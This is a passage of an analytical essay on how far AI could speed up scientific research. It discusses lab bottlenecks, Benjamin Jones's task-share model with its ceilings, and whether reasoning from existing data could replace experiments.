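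The AI Futures Project thinks such examples come from cautious institutions, whereas the boldest users determine the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The 76 and 12 percent figures probably measure different habits. Even the higher figure is weak evidence about new treatments, because doctors can question a chatbot without anyone's approval but need approval to give patients an experimental drug.

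### Self-improving AI

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods could be sped up without limit. People benefit from AI when they use it, so a better method changes little until it is put to use. In the follow-up guide, they extend this argument to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems. Many limits on the power of AI, they write, "are (and should be) external" to the systems. An AI that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for the mice in its experiment to age and for the ethics committee to meet.

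In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The admission is sensible, because their argument shows that self-improvement would not directly remove an external limit but cannot rule out that a much more capable AI would find another route, such as a test in cells that made testing in mice unnecessary.

The phrase "are (and should be)" combines a prediction with policy advice, and Narayanan and Kapoor openly offer both. They predict that AI's effects will spread over decades and that societies probably won't allow experiments on people to multiply quickly. They also advise societies not to allow it, and recommend that people remain in control of AI through audits, monitoring and restricted access.

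Mice will age at the same rate whatever governments decide, so the prediction about elapsed time doesn't depend on whether anyone follows the advice. The need for permission, however, limits an AI only as long as people keep the power to grant it. If a country let an AI approve its own drug trials, that limit would disappear there, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be wrong even if their advice was good.

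There is some evidence that people would be reluctant to let AI make important decisions on its own. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, authors from both camps agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including government decision-making. The *AI 2027* authors added that handing over important decisions might make sense one day, once people had rigorously shown the systems to be trustworthy. So they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that people would have to grant an AI authority, and their disagreement is partly about when it could earn that authority.

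The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi object more broadly to the idea that AI will sweep institutions away. Their *AI as Social Technology* (2026) compares the AI of some forecasts to the alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent. In those forecasts, AI dissolves human institutions and leaves only progress. The comparison fits some writers who expect fast progress less well. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, expect institutions to fall behind rather than dissolve.

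Narayanan and Kapoor do not defend every delay. They mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost. They want to reform such barriers, but they think better AI will not remove them for us.

### Blekhman's inventory

Blekhman lists what slows laboratories in biomedical research, and divides the causes into physical, institutional and human ones. Neither Kelly nor Narayanan and Kapoor provide such a list.

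Science is slow partly for physical reasons, because it takes time to grow cells and transport samples. Breeding mice with the right combination of genes takes many months, and in some diseases the first meaningful result comes only after the animals have aged. Chemicals arrive late, shared instruments have waiting lists, and experiments fail and have to be repeated.

Institutional causes of delay include the wait for grant money, and most proposals also go through years of revision and resubmission. Separate committees approve research on people, research on animals and work with dangerous microbes. University lawyers negotiate agreements before one laboratory can send another its data or materials, and access to protected genetic data requires separate approval.

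The human causes of delay include the years it takes to train an independent scientist, slow hiring, and visa delays for trainees from abroad. Enrolling participants in a clinical study can take years. Finally, during peer review, editors may need months to find willing reviewers, and authors may spend years on revisions.

This is why Blekhman thinks faster reading will save little time. In his hypothetical calculation, doing 5 percent of the work a hundred times faster would shorten a five-year project by just under three months. If the same project included a 12-to-18-month wait for a grant, getting the money within four weeks, as he recommends, would save about 11 to 17 months.

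Blekhman compares AI in science to computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived in the late 1990s, after firms had reorganised their work and retrained their staff. Blekhman expects AI to follow a similar course, or a worse one, and looks to universities, funders and journals to reorganise.

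### A tool or a researcher

Defenders of the fast view can accept Blekhman's calculation but object that he treats AI as a tool inside today's institutions. Byrnes makes a similar objection to economists. Blekhman's claim that AI improves almost none of his bottlenecks is about current systems. An autonomous researcher would work on the slow 95 percent too. It could rewrite the grant application on the day the reviews came back, find a laboratory with a free instrument, and recruit staff when it needed physical work done.

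The blogger oliviahelens makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026). The post argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world, whereas AI can act on the world itself and can hire both people and other AIs. It attributes slow adoption to institutions rather than to AI, and allows that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that AI is an ordinary technology, but a slow institution still delays a patient waiting for a drug as much as a slow machine would.

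Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this objection. The joint statement in Asterisk defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best people. Until it exists, both camps expect that automating one part of research will leave the whole process limited by another part. Strong AGI could automate that part too, so both camps agree that it would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade.

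Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an autonomous AI researcher will arrive so soon. They think the ability to do such work depends on both the AI and its surroundings, so developers could not finish building it in a laboratory. The AI would have to learn from its successes and failures in the world, which would limit the pace of development. But their argument is about when such a researcher will exist, and it leaves open what the researcher could do about Blekhman's list.

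| Source of delay | What an autonomous researcher could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Write, revise and review proposals | The funder's choice and a limited budget |
| Peer review | Review papers, redo analyses, revise text | New experiments that reviewers request |
| Training and hiring | Fill desk jobs with copies of itself | People for manual work, until robots replace them |
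| Shared instruments | Schedule them better, find spare capacity | Building and installing more of them |
| Contracts between universities | Draft and negotiate the terms | Signatures from both sides |
| Recruiting participants | Search records and contact candidates | Enough suitable patients, and their consent |
| Ethics, animal and biosafety approval | Prepare the application and answer questions | The committee's decision |
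| Cells, breeding and ageing | Choose better experiments and avoid failures | Growth, pregnancy and ageing |

The argument that autonomous AI would remove bottlenecks is strongest for training and hiring, since a new copy of an AI needs no doctorate or visa. It also holds for much of peer review, because an AI could read a paper the day it arrived and editors would no longer have to search for volunteers. But if the reviewer asked for another experiment on old mice, researchers would still have to obtain the mice and run the experiment.

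AI could shorten the months that people spend writing and reviewing grant proposals, but the budget would stay the same, so most applicants would still have to try again. If every laboratory could submit ten excellent proposals instead of one, funders would receive ten times as many and could fund no more than before. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about this kind of arms race, in which each competitor becomes more productive and society gains little.

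An autonomous researcher could also save some time in animal research without making any animal grow faster. Suppose an experiment on ageing mice takes 18 months and works half the time. Repeating it until it succeeds will take two attempts on average, or 36 months. If better planning raised the success rate to 90 percent, the average would fall to 20 months. Careful selection can similarly shorten breeding. To move a mutation into a standard strain of mice, breeders traditionally cross the animals for about ten generations. They can manage with about five if they test the DNA of each litter and breed only from the most suitable pups, though each generation still takes as long as before.

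Nobody has measured how much of Blekhman's 95 percent the reply applies to. If it applied to half, and an AI did both that half and the reading instantly, 47.5 percent of the original time would remain and the project would finish about 2.1 times as fast. That speedup is much larger than Blekhman's calculation allows, but still far short of tenfold.

The reply applies least to approvals, even though the paperwork around them is easy to automate. The AI Futures Project suggests that an AI company with superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. A committee might agree to meet every week instead of every month, or to approve a standard procedure once and for all, as Capable arranged for its animal tests, but the committee would still be making the decision. Consent is even more personal. An AI could explain a trial to a patient clearly, in any language and at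 any hour, but if she wanted a week to talk it over with her family, the trial would have to wait a week for her answer.

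## The case that it depends on the share of research AI can do

Much of Blekhman's list would not apply to a mathematician, who has no mice to breed or patients to recruit. People who hold the task-share view therefore expect AI to speed up some fields much more than others. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, expressed this idea as an economic model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), partly to quantify what Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence.

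### Research as an average of many tasks

In the model, research consists of many tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the data. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make as much progress as possible. People can do any task, though perhaps badly, and machines can do some. Machines here include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. Progress can mean whatever the laboratory wants to improve, from its knowledge of one protein to the length of human life.

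The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which Jones writes as θ (theta). The machines' share grows whenever a machine becomes the cheaper way to do a task.

Theta determines which kind of average combines the tasks. Suppose a laboratory performs one task at a level of 10 and another, equally important, at a level of 90. The ordinary average is 50 and corresponds to θ = 1. The geometric average, which is the square root of 10 × 90, is 30 and corresponds to θ = 0. The harmonic average, at θ = −1, is 18. As θ falls further, the result approaches 10, the level of the weaker task. For *n* equally important tasks with levels *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the general formula is:

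research output = ((*r*₁ᶿ + *r*₂ᶿ + … + *r*ₙᶿ) / *n*)^(1/θ)

When θ is below zero, strength at one task can only partly make up for weakness at another. If the better task in the example improved from 90 to infinity, the harmonic average would rise only from 18 to 20, while the ordinary and geometric averages would grow without limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for physical limits fits a geometric average, which is the case where θ is zero. Much of the disagreement between their forecast and Jones's model therefore depends on whether θ is zero or clearly negative.

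In a talk in April 2026, Jones gave everyday examples of bottlenecks (transcript in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026). A rocket with a thousand good parts and no engine does not fly, and healthy organs cannot save a person if a critical one fails. He also warned against judging AI by exam results, because an exam mark is an ordinary average and the outcome of a research project often isn't. If a project has 50 steps that must all succeed, and an AI gets each one right 98 percent of the time, the project succeeds about 36 percent of the time.

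### The evidence on theta

Jones usually sets θ at −1, mainly because of a study of teams by Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019). They estimated the citation impact of individual scientists and inventors, then looked for the kind of average that best predicted the impact of their joint papers and patents. It was typically close to the harmonic average, which corresponds to θ = −1. If one teammate's work usually received 10 citations and the other's 90, their joint paper would receive about 18, not the simple average of 50. Jones reports that the estimates of θ across hundreds of fields were always below zero, with a median of about −1.

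This evidence is about how people combine, and applying it to tasks takes a further assumption. It could overstate how much tasks depend on one another, because a famous scientist might give little time to a paper with an unknown colleague, which would lower the paper's impact even if no task held it back. It could also understate that dependence, because colleagues can cover for one another, but even a brilliant analysis cannot replace an experiment that nobody ran. Jones acknowledges that the study varied the people and not the machines, but he thinks the same principles apply.

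Jones also argues from computing and from history. Amdahl's law uses a harmonic average, so θ is exactly −1 for a program whose steps run one after another. He says that one calculation in a large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate. In his talk, he compared the growth in calculations per dollar over the last five decades, a factor of about 10¹⁷, with the growth in average productivity in the economy, which roughly tripled.

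The historical comparison depends on computing's weight in the average. If that weight were 2 percent and the average were geometric, a 10¹⁷-fold improvement in computing would raise the average only about 2.2-fold, even though θ would be zero. Small gains from a powerful machine are therefore evidence of strong bottlenecks only if the machine took over a large part of the work. Jones thinks statistical software took over a large part of the work in economics, and that telescopes did in astronomy.

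According to Jones, a published comment on Jones's paper by the economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) discusses particle physics, where computers radically improved some of the main tasks but people still do a high share of the important work. New tools can also create new tasks for people. For example, when a detector records millions of collisions, physicists have to decide which ones are worth keeping. If AI has the same effect, the share of tasks it does could grow more slowly than its abilities.

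### How high the ceiling is

Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones assigns the remaining third to machines. If AI made the tasks machines already do infinitely productive but took over no human work, progress would be 2.25 times as fast with θ at −1. But Jones notes that much of this third goes on buildings and materials, which better AI might not improve. If AI could perform only half of the machine tasks, making that half infinitely productive would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

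Both figures follow from one rule. At θ = −1, the highest possible speed-up is:

ceiling = 1 / *u*²

Here *u* is the share of the original spending that goes to tasks AI does not improve. In the first case *u* is two thirds, which gives 2.25, and in the second it is five sixths, which gives 1.44.

The square comes from two gains. With a harmonic average, each task slows research in proportion to 1/*r*, so a task done half as well causes twice the delay. A laboratory that divides its money in the best way spends most on the tasks that slow it most, and at θ = −1 each task's share of spending equals its share of the total delay. Suppose machine tasks cause a third of the delay. If AI removes that third, progress becomes 1.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. Those tasks also now cost almost nothing, so the laboratory can move a third of its budget to the remaining tasks. Their funding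 rises to 1.5 times its previous level, which speeds progress by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25.

Jones used a lower number in his talk because he left out the second gain, which comes from moving money to the remaining tasks. He said that making half the tasks in cancer research infinitely productive would only double progress, because the harmonic average of one and infinity is two. If those tasks had taken half the budget and the laboratory could spend that money on the other tasks, progress would be four times as fast.

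AI would make a larger difference by taking over work that people do. The table gives the ceilings for a superintelligence that is infinitely productive at every task it takes over and at every existing machine task. Jones gives the figures 4 and 225, and the others follow from his formula. For other values of θ, the exponent in the rule changes from 2 to 1 + 1/|θ|, where |θ| is θ without its minus sign.

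| Human tasks AI takes over | Spending it does not improve | Ceiling at θ = −2 | Ceiling at θ = −1 | Ceiling at θ = −½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1/2 | 2.8 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50 percent | 1/3 | 5.2 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 90 percent | 1/15 | 58 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |

The ceiling is sensitive to θ, so the uncertainty about the team study matters a good deal. If θ were −0.1, a superintelligence that took over only a quarter of human tasks could still make progress about 2,000 times faster, and the ceiling would hardly be a constraint.

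Jones calls AI "transformative" if it makes progress at least ten times as fast, roughly the increase in economic growth that came with the Industrial Revolution. At θ = −1, AI would have to take over about half of human research tasks to do this, however intelligent it was. Above that threshold, taking over more tasks greatly reduces the intelligence required. Machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now if AI did 60 percent of the human tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it did 80 percent.

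But to speed up research, machines would have to do the tasks for less than people cost, as well as be able to do them. Suppose machines do half of all research tasks and take a third of the spending. In the model, this means that they do the same work as people for a quarter of the cost. If they took over the remaining tasks at a quarter of the cost too, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If they did the remaining tasks for the same cost as people, progress would not speed up at all, because laboratories could not buy any more research with the same budget.

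### When physical steps remain

Even the 90 percent row of the table assumes that AI makes every microscope, chemical and laboratory building infinitely productive. A more realistic case leaves some of them as they are. Jones does not combine this with taking over human tasks, but his model allows it. Suppose that physical steps AI cannot improve take one sixth of spending, machine tasks it can improve take another sixth, and people take the remaining two thirds. These shares are only an illustration, and nobody has measured them for a particular field. With θ at −1, the arithmetic is:

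| Human tasks AI takes over | Spending it does not improve | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| 50 percent | 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 1/15 + 1/6 = 7/30 | 18 times |
| 100 percent | 1/6 | 36 times |

More autonomy makes a large difference here, and automating the last tenth of the human work doubles the maximum speedup. However, even an AI that needed no people could make progress at most 36 times as fast. To make progress ten times as fast, it would have to take over about 78 percent of the human tasks, or about 53 percent if no physical steps remained.

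Some human tasks are manual, such as feeding mice or drawing blood from patients. If a quarter of the human work in this example was manual, an AI with task autonomy but no physical autonomy could take over at most the other three quarters, and the ceiling would be 9 times. Robots that did the manual work could raise it to 36 times.

How much AI could speed up a field depends on the share of research spending that goes to physical steps. At θ = −1, if that share were 1 percent, as it might be in some kinds of software research, automating all human tasks could make progress at most 10,000 times as fast. If it were half, the limit would be 4 times. Once the share exceeds about 32 percent, no amount of autonomy can make progress ten times as fast. Jones draws a similar contrast without giving figures. He thinks superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software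 design but might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly.

The physical share can also change. If AI had taken over everything else and laboratory costs then halved, the ceiling in the example would double to 72. The model is therefore compatible with much of the fast view, provided that someone explains how the physical steps would become cheaper, because the model takes their cost as given.

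### Progress per dollar and progress per year

Jones's model measures how much progress a research budget buys. It doesn't account for time spent waiting, so the ceiling can be much too high for someone who cares about how soon progress comes.

In a hypothetical cancer trial, following patients for five years takes just 1 percent of the budget because most of the money goes to treating them at the start. If AI made everything else infinitely productive, the rule would allow 10,000 times as much progress for the same money. But the first results would still take five years, however many trials the laboratory ran at once.

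If the physical steps in the earlier example also took one sixth of a project's duration, and money could not shorten them, moving money to those steps would not speed up a single project, which would finish at most six times as fast. A laboratory could still complete 36 times as many projects for the same money if it could run them in parallel. But if each project needed the previous one's result, the laboratory could complete them at most six times as fast.

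Jones's model also assigns no cost to getting permission, apart from the work of applying for it. On a podcast by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, the economist Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics said that more ideas for proteins would not remove the bottlenecks of drug approval and adoption by doctors. AI might take over all the paperwork in this process, and with it almost all the spending. The model would then give a very high ceiling, even though the developer would still have to wait for a decision.

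Jones mentions two further limits. His multiples describe only the first jump in the pace of progress. Later gains will be smaller if discoveries become harder to make, and he cites evidence of this for both economic growth and the improvement of computer chips. The model also holds wages and equipment prices fixed, which is reasonable for one laboratory. But if every laboratory tried to spend its savings on the same instruments and technicians, wages and prices would rise and the savings would buy less.

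### From one field to the whole economy

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid progress in some fields could make up for slow progress in others, since overall progress is an average. Jones agrees that it is an average but thinks weak parts dominate this one too, which he calls a "double bottleneck". For example, someone whose cancer treatment became ten times as effective could still develop dementia. If cancer and dementia care had equal weight and only cancer care improved tenfold, their ordinary average would rise to 5.5 times the original level, but their harmonic average, which gives more weight to low values, would rise to only 1.8 times. Raising average productivity or lifespan would therefore require progress in most fields.

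He does not regard smaller accelerations as a disappointment. Productivity in the United States has grown by about 1.8 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. If AI made that growth 1.44 times as fast, or 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's level, compared with about 15 times at 1.8 percent.

Stanford economist Charles Jones, who did not create the research model, reaches a similar conclusion about economic growth in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He thinks growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, which delays the largest gains. He observes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

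He and Christopher Tonetti tried to estimate how automation has affected growth so far. In a preliminary version of *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), they found that machines' productivity at individual tasks had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. According to a summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), they found that around half of past economic growth came from automation. In slides on the same research, Jones and Tonetti assume that the next tasks to be automated are on average those with the highest labour costs. If that held in research, automating a quarter of human tasks would save more than a quarter of spending on people, and the ceilings in the tables would be too low.

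### Economists who expect AI to do more

Both models assume a fixed set of tasks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, criticises this assumption in Jones and Tonetti's work. The blogger suspects that the disagreement comes from different beliefs about how general-purpose AI will be. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth rises to 13 percent a year by 2040, whereas the blogger expects at least 30 percent. The post is weak evidence because it offers a forecast without a competing estimate of θ. But it does point out that the models leave out the possibility of eliminating a task altogether. For example, a laboratory that used cells instead of mice would no longer be slowed down by breeding mice, however bad AI was at it.

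A change in the list of tasks can also reduce how much AI helps, as Hall's example from particle physics suggests. Checking the cells against animals or people would be a new task. The ceiling depends on whether the new list contains less work that AI cannot improve than the old one.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks beliefs about weak links explain most of the gap between economists and people in the AI industry. He cites two projections from Jones and Tonetti's paper. In one, AI makes output 4 percent higher by 2040, and in the other, a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. AI company leaders often expect large effects within years. The first table shows how people could disagree this much even if they agreed about how intelligent AI would become. Someone who expects AI to do a quarter of human research tasks and someone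 who expects it to do 90 percent would disagree about the ceiling by a factor of more than 50.

Garicano is more optimistic than many economists, despite his point about drug approval. He thinks the gains depend mainly on whether AI needs supervision. As long as a lawyer has to check an AI's work, the lawyer's time remains the bottleneck and the gains are small. Once the AI can do the job alone, he expects the gains to jump suddenly. A profession could therefore seem to change little for a long time and then change rapidly.

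The same jump appears in the worked example, where the ceiling doubles when AI takes over the last tenth of the human tasks. Without the physical steps, the ceiling would be 225 times when AI does 90 percent of those tasks, and there would be no ceiling when it does all of them. If supervision is the last task that people do, going from nearly autonomous to fully autonomous AI could matter more than all the earlier steps. This is the task-share view's best argument for the importance of autonomy, and it applies most to research done entirely on computers.

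### Measuring the share field by field

The model's usefulness depends on the numbers people put into it. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides innovation into searches for questions, ideas, designs and tests, and thinks AI is currently best at searching for designs. AI does well when there are too many possibilities to try them all, a clear goal to train for, and either enough data or a way to simulate it. In drug discovery, choosing a molecule from around 10⁶⁰ candidates meets all these conditions. Choosing which disease mechanism to target is a different search. The same improvement in AI could meet a different bottleneck in each field.

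Jones suggests using AI benchmarks to measure the shares. His example is PaperBench, in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Its developers divided the work into 8,316 separately graded parts and recorded how well and how quickly people and AI did them. The best system at the time, in 2025, completed 21 percent of the work. Much stronger systems have appeared since, so the figure illustrates the method better than it measures what AI can do today. Replicating a paper also doesn't involve choosing the research question.

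Researchers could estimate θ in a similar way, by giving some teams much better help with one task, such as data analysis, and measuring how much the finished research improved. If better analysis did little for the result until the experiments improved too, θ would be well below zero. Such a study would be fairly quick in machine learning. It would take much longer in drug discovery, because researchers would have to test the resulting compounds in cells and animals to learn whether the extra help had made a difference.

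## Whether reasoning can replace experiments

In Jones's model, work that AI cannot improve limits the pace of research, and in most natural sciences much of that work is experiments. The limit would rise if an AI could get the same answers from simulations or existing data. The first of the six methods in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* is to use old observations. How much time this could save depends on what the observations contain.

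Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs, makes this more precise. For two theories, A and B:

odds of A against B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

A better reasoner can think of theories that nobody had considered and calculate more accurately what each one predicts. But if two theories make the existing data equally probable, those data can't change the odds between them. To change the odds, somebody has to measure something the theories predict differently.

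### Mercury's orbit

In Yudkowsky and Soares's main example from physics, Einstein's general theory of relativity, the existing data did separate the theories. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts a little with every orbit. By the 1880s astronomers knew that this shift was about 43 arcseconds per century larger than Newton's theory could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated the extra shift from an unfinished version of the new theory and got 18 arcseconds. The finished version gave 43 in November 1915. Gunnar Nordström's rival theory predicted a shift in the wrong direction. Anyone who could do the mathematics could therefore reject both Nordström's theory and Einstein's draft without waiting for the eclipse of 1919.

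Few scientists have data this clean. Planets move through almost empty space, and the Sun supplies nearly all the pull on them. Astronomers could calculate and subtract the other planets' effect on Mercury's orbit, a shift of about 530 arcseconds per century. Physicists also had few rival theories to consider, and Einstein's had no adjustable number he could have chosen to produce the 43 arcseconds.

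In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. In 1859 he explained the extra shift in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing unseen matter close to the Sun, perhaps a small planet, whose mass and orbit he could adjust to fit the shift. Astronomers looked for the planet for decades, but it does not exist. Le Verrier reasoned equally well both times, and astronomers needed telescopes to find out which inference was right.

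### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made a bolder claim in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. The stars begin to flicker, and the people of an Earth much cleverer than ours realise that the flickering is a message. It arrives at one bit per second, and after about five hours they notice that it has begun roughly to repeat itself after 16,384 bits, and that neighbouring groups of 32 bits differ only slightly. They guess that each group is a coloured dot in a picture. The dots change less in one direction than in the other, which they would not expect of a flat image. From a handful of such images they work out a great deal about the senders' universe, long before the senders, who live far more slowly, notice anything.

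The people in the story stand for a fast AI, and the slow senders stand for us. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence making ideal use of evidence could watch a falling apple on a webcam and be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, thinks this is wrong or at least misleading.

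Simple arithmetic supports the objection. Three frames give the apple's height at three moments, and a parabola can pass through any three heights, so the frames can't even show whether the acceleration was constant. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's theory by less than one part in a billion. A camera that located the apple to within a thousandth of the picture's height would be about a million times too coarse to detect that correction, so the fraction in Bayes' rule would be almost exactly 1.

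Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would think of general relativity, and the arithmetic does not rule that out. But an AI able to invent the theory from three frames could also invent many others that fit the frames equally well, and it would need evidence such as Mercury's orbit to choose between them. The story is a good reminder that people overlook much of what their data contain, but a video can hold millions of bits and still have none that are relevant to the question.

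### What AlphaFold learned from

AlphaFold has replaced some laboratory work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and measuring that shape can take a laboratory months or years. In a 2020 contest, teams predicted shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. For about two thirds of the proteins, AlphaFold's prediction was roughly as accurate as a measurement. Google DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists often use them instead of measuring the shapes themselves.

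Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* points out that the decades of measurements behind AlphaFold form a narrow, specialised collection. Laboratories had deposited about 170,000 measured structures in a public archive founded in 1971. AlphaFold also compares the same protein across many species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so the sequences contain clues to the shape. No person could have found those clues by eye in millions of sequences.

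So earlier experiments made later ones unnecessary. A cleverer system might have needed fewer structures, but nobody knows how many fewer. The problem also suited machine learning unusually well because researchers had asked the same question about thousands of proteins and recorded every answer in the same form. No comparable archive records what happens in the human body when someone changes the activity of a given protein.

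### Where existing data run out

Particle physicists often know which measurement they lack. Neutrinos are very light particles that come in three masses. Experiments have shown how the masses differ, but not whether one neutrino is heavier than the other two or lighter. An underground detector in southern China began collecting data on this in August 2025, and its designers expected to need about six years for a reasonably firm answer. A superhuman physicist could design a better detector or combine the results of several experiments, but physicists have known about both possible orderings for decades and still need data to tell which is correct.

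More reasoning can make it harder to choose between theories by producing more of them. Supersymmetry, for example, predicts a partner for every known particle but does not specify the partners' masses. When the Large Hadron Collider did not find any, physicists could often save the theory by assuming the partners were heavier.

Chaotic systems limit prediction even when scientists know the right theory. If an error doubles every *T* days, starts at *e* and makes the forecast useless when it reaches *E*, then:

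length of forecast = *T* × log₂(*E* / *e*)

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 5 degrees.

| Error at the start | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 11.3 days |
| 0.01 degrees | 17.9 days |
| 0.001 degrees | 24.6 days |
| 0.0001 degrees | 31.2 days |

Each extra digit of precision extends the forecast by 6.6 days, because an error must double about 3.3 times to grow tenfold. Forecasters have to get the extra digits from instruments, and each digit is harder to get than the last. In the real atmosphere, an extra digit adds less time than the formula gives, because errors in small features such as individual clouds double much faster.

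Within this limit, reasoning from old data can still achieve a lot. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from about four decades of weather records, beat the leading conventional ten-day forecast on about 90 percent of the measures its developers tested in 2023. Chaos also matters less when scientists want to predict an average. Anyone can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Most medical questions are also about averages, such as how many patients will survive for five years.

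In cell biology, the main obstacle to replacing experiments with reasoning is that nobody has measured most of the relevant quantities. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, or about 200 million pairs. The effect of changing both genes in a pair can differ between a liver cell and a nerve cell, and between the first hour and the third day. A perfect reasoner with a complete list of a cell's parts would still not know how fast most of the cell's reactions run.

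### Predicting how cells respond

A model could make up for some of the missing measurements if it learned general rules from existing ones. Researchers have tested this with experiments that use CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of one or two genes and then measure the activity of all the others in individual cells. The most ambitious models are foundation models, large neural networks that first learn patterns from millions of cells and then adapt to a particular task.

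In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. In one data set, experimenters had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. One simple method added the two genes' separate effects. If activating one gene raised a third gene's activity by 3 units and activating another raised it by 2, the method predicted that activating both would raise it by 5. None of the seven models beat the simple methods. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of the drug company Pfizer also found that a simple method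 outperformed the best deep-learning models.

Another 2025 paper, *Systema*, compared three established methods with simple averages on ten data sets covering five cell lines, and found that the methods and the averages performed about equally well. One likely reason is that many genetic changes affect cells in similar ways, for example by slowing their growth. A model can then get a good score by predicting the typical response every time, even if it has learned nothing about the particular gene.

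Results from 2026 are similar. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* covers the easier problem of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a stimulus after researchers have seen how other groups respond. A method without neural networks did at least as well as the deep models on four data sets. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* reports that every model had the most trouble with a data set in which experimenters had silenced genes across the whole genome. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was modest for all of them.

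Developers of these models reasonably object to the scoring. Most genes barely react to any one change, so a method that predicts almost no change can have a small average error while missing the few genes that matter for finding a drug. *VCBench* (2026) cites a paper published this year in Nature Biotechnology reporting that deep models can outperform simple methods on better-calibrated measures. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, concludes that many benchmarks favour the simple methods, that foundation models do better on the measures used in several newer ones, and that the question is still open.

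These results concern specialised models, whereas Amodei's virtual biologist could also read the literature and notice that two genes belong to the same pathway. There is slight evidence that this would help. In the harmonised benchmark, models that represented genes by numbers derived from written descriptions did especially well at predicting the genes that react most when proteins misfold, a response that biologists have studied closely. But the literature contains much less about most genes, so even a better reader would soon exhaust what is known about them.

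The tests do not show whether the models fail because they learn badly or because the data do not contain the answer. Better AI would fix only the first problem. For now, researchers still have to silence an unfamiliar gene to find out what that does to a cell.

### Simulations that have replaced tests

Regulators or drug developers trust a few medical simulations enough to skip an animal test. In 2008 the Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, developed by the universities of Virginia and Padua, in place of animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. The simulator had 300 virtual patients. Its equations drew on a study of 204 healthy people in which researchers used chemical tracers to follow glucose through the body after a meal. Developers could go from the simulator to small trials in people.

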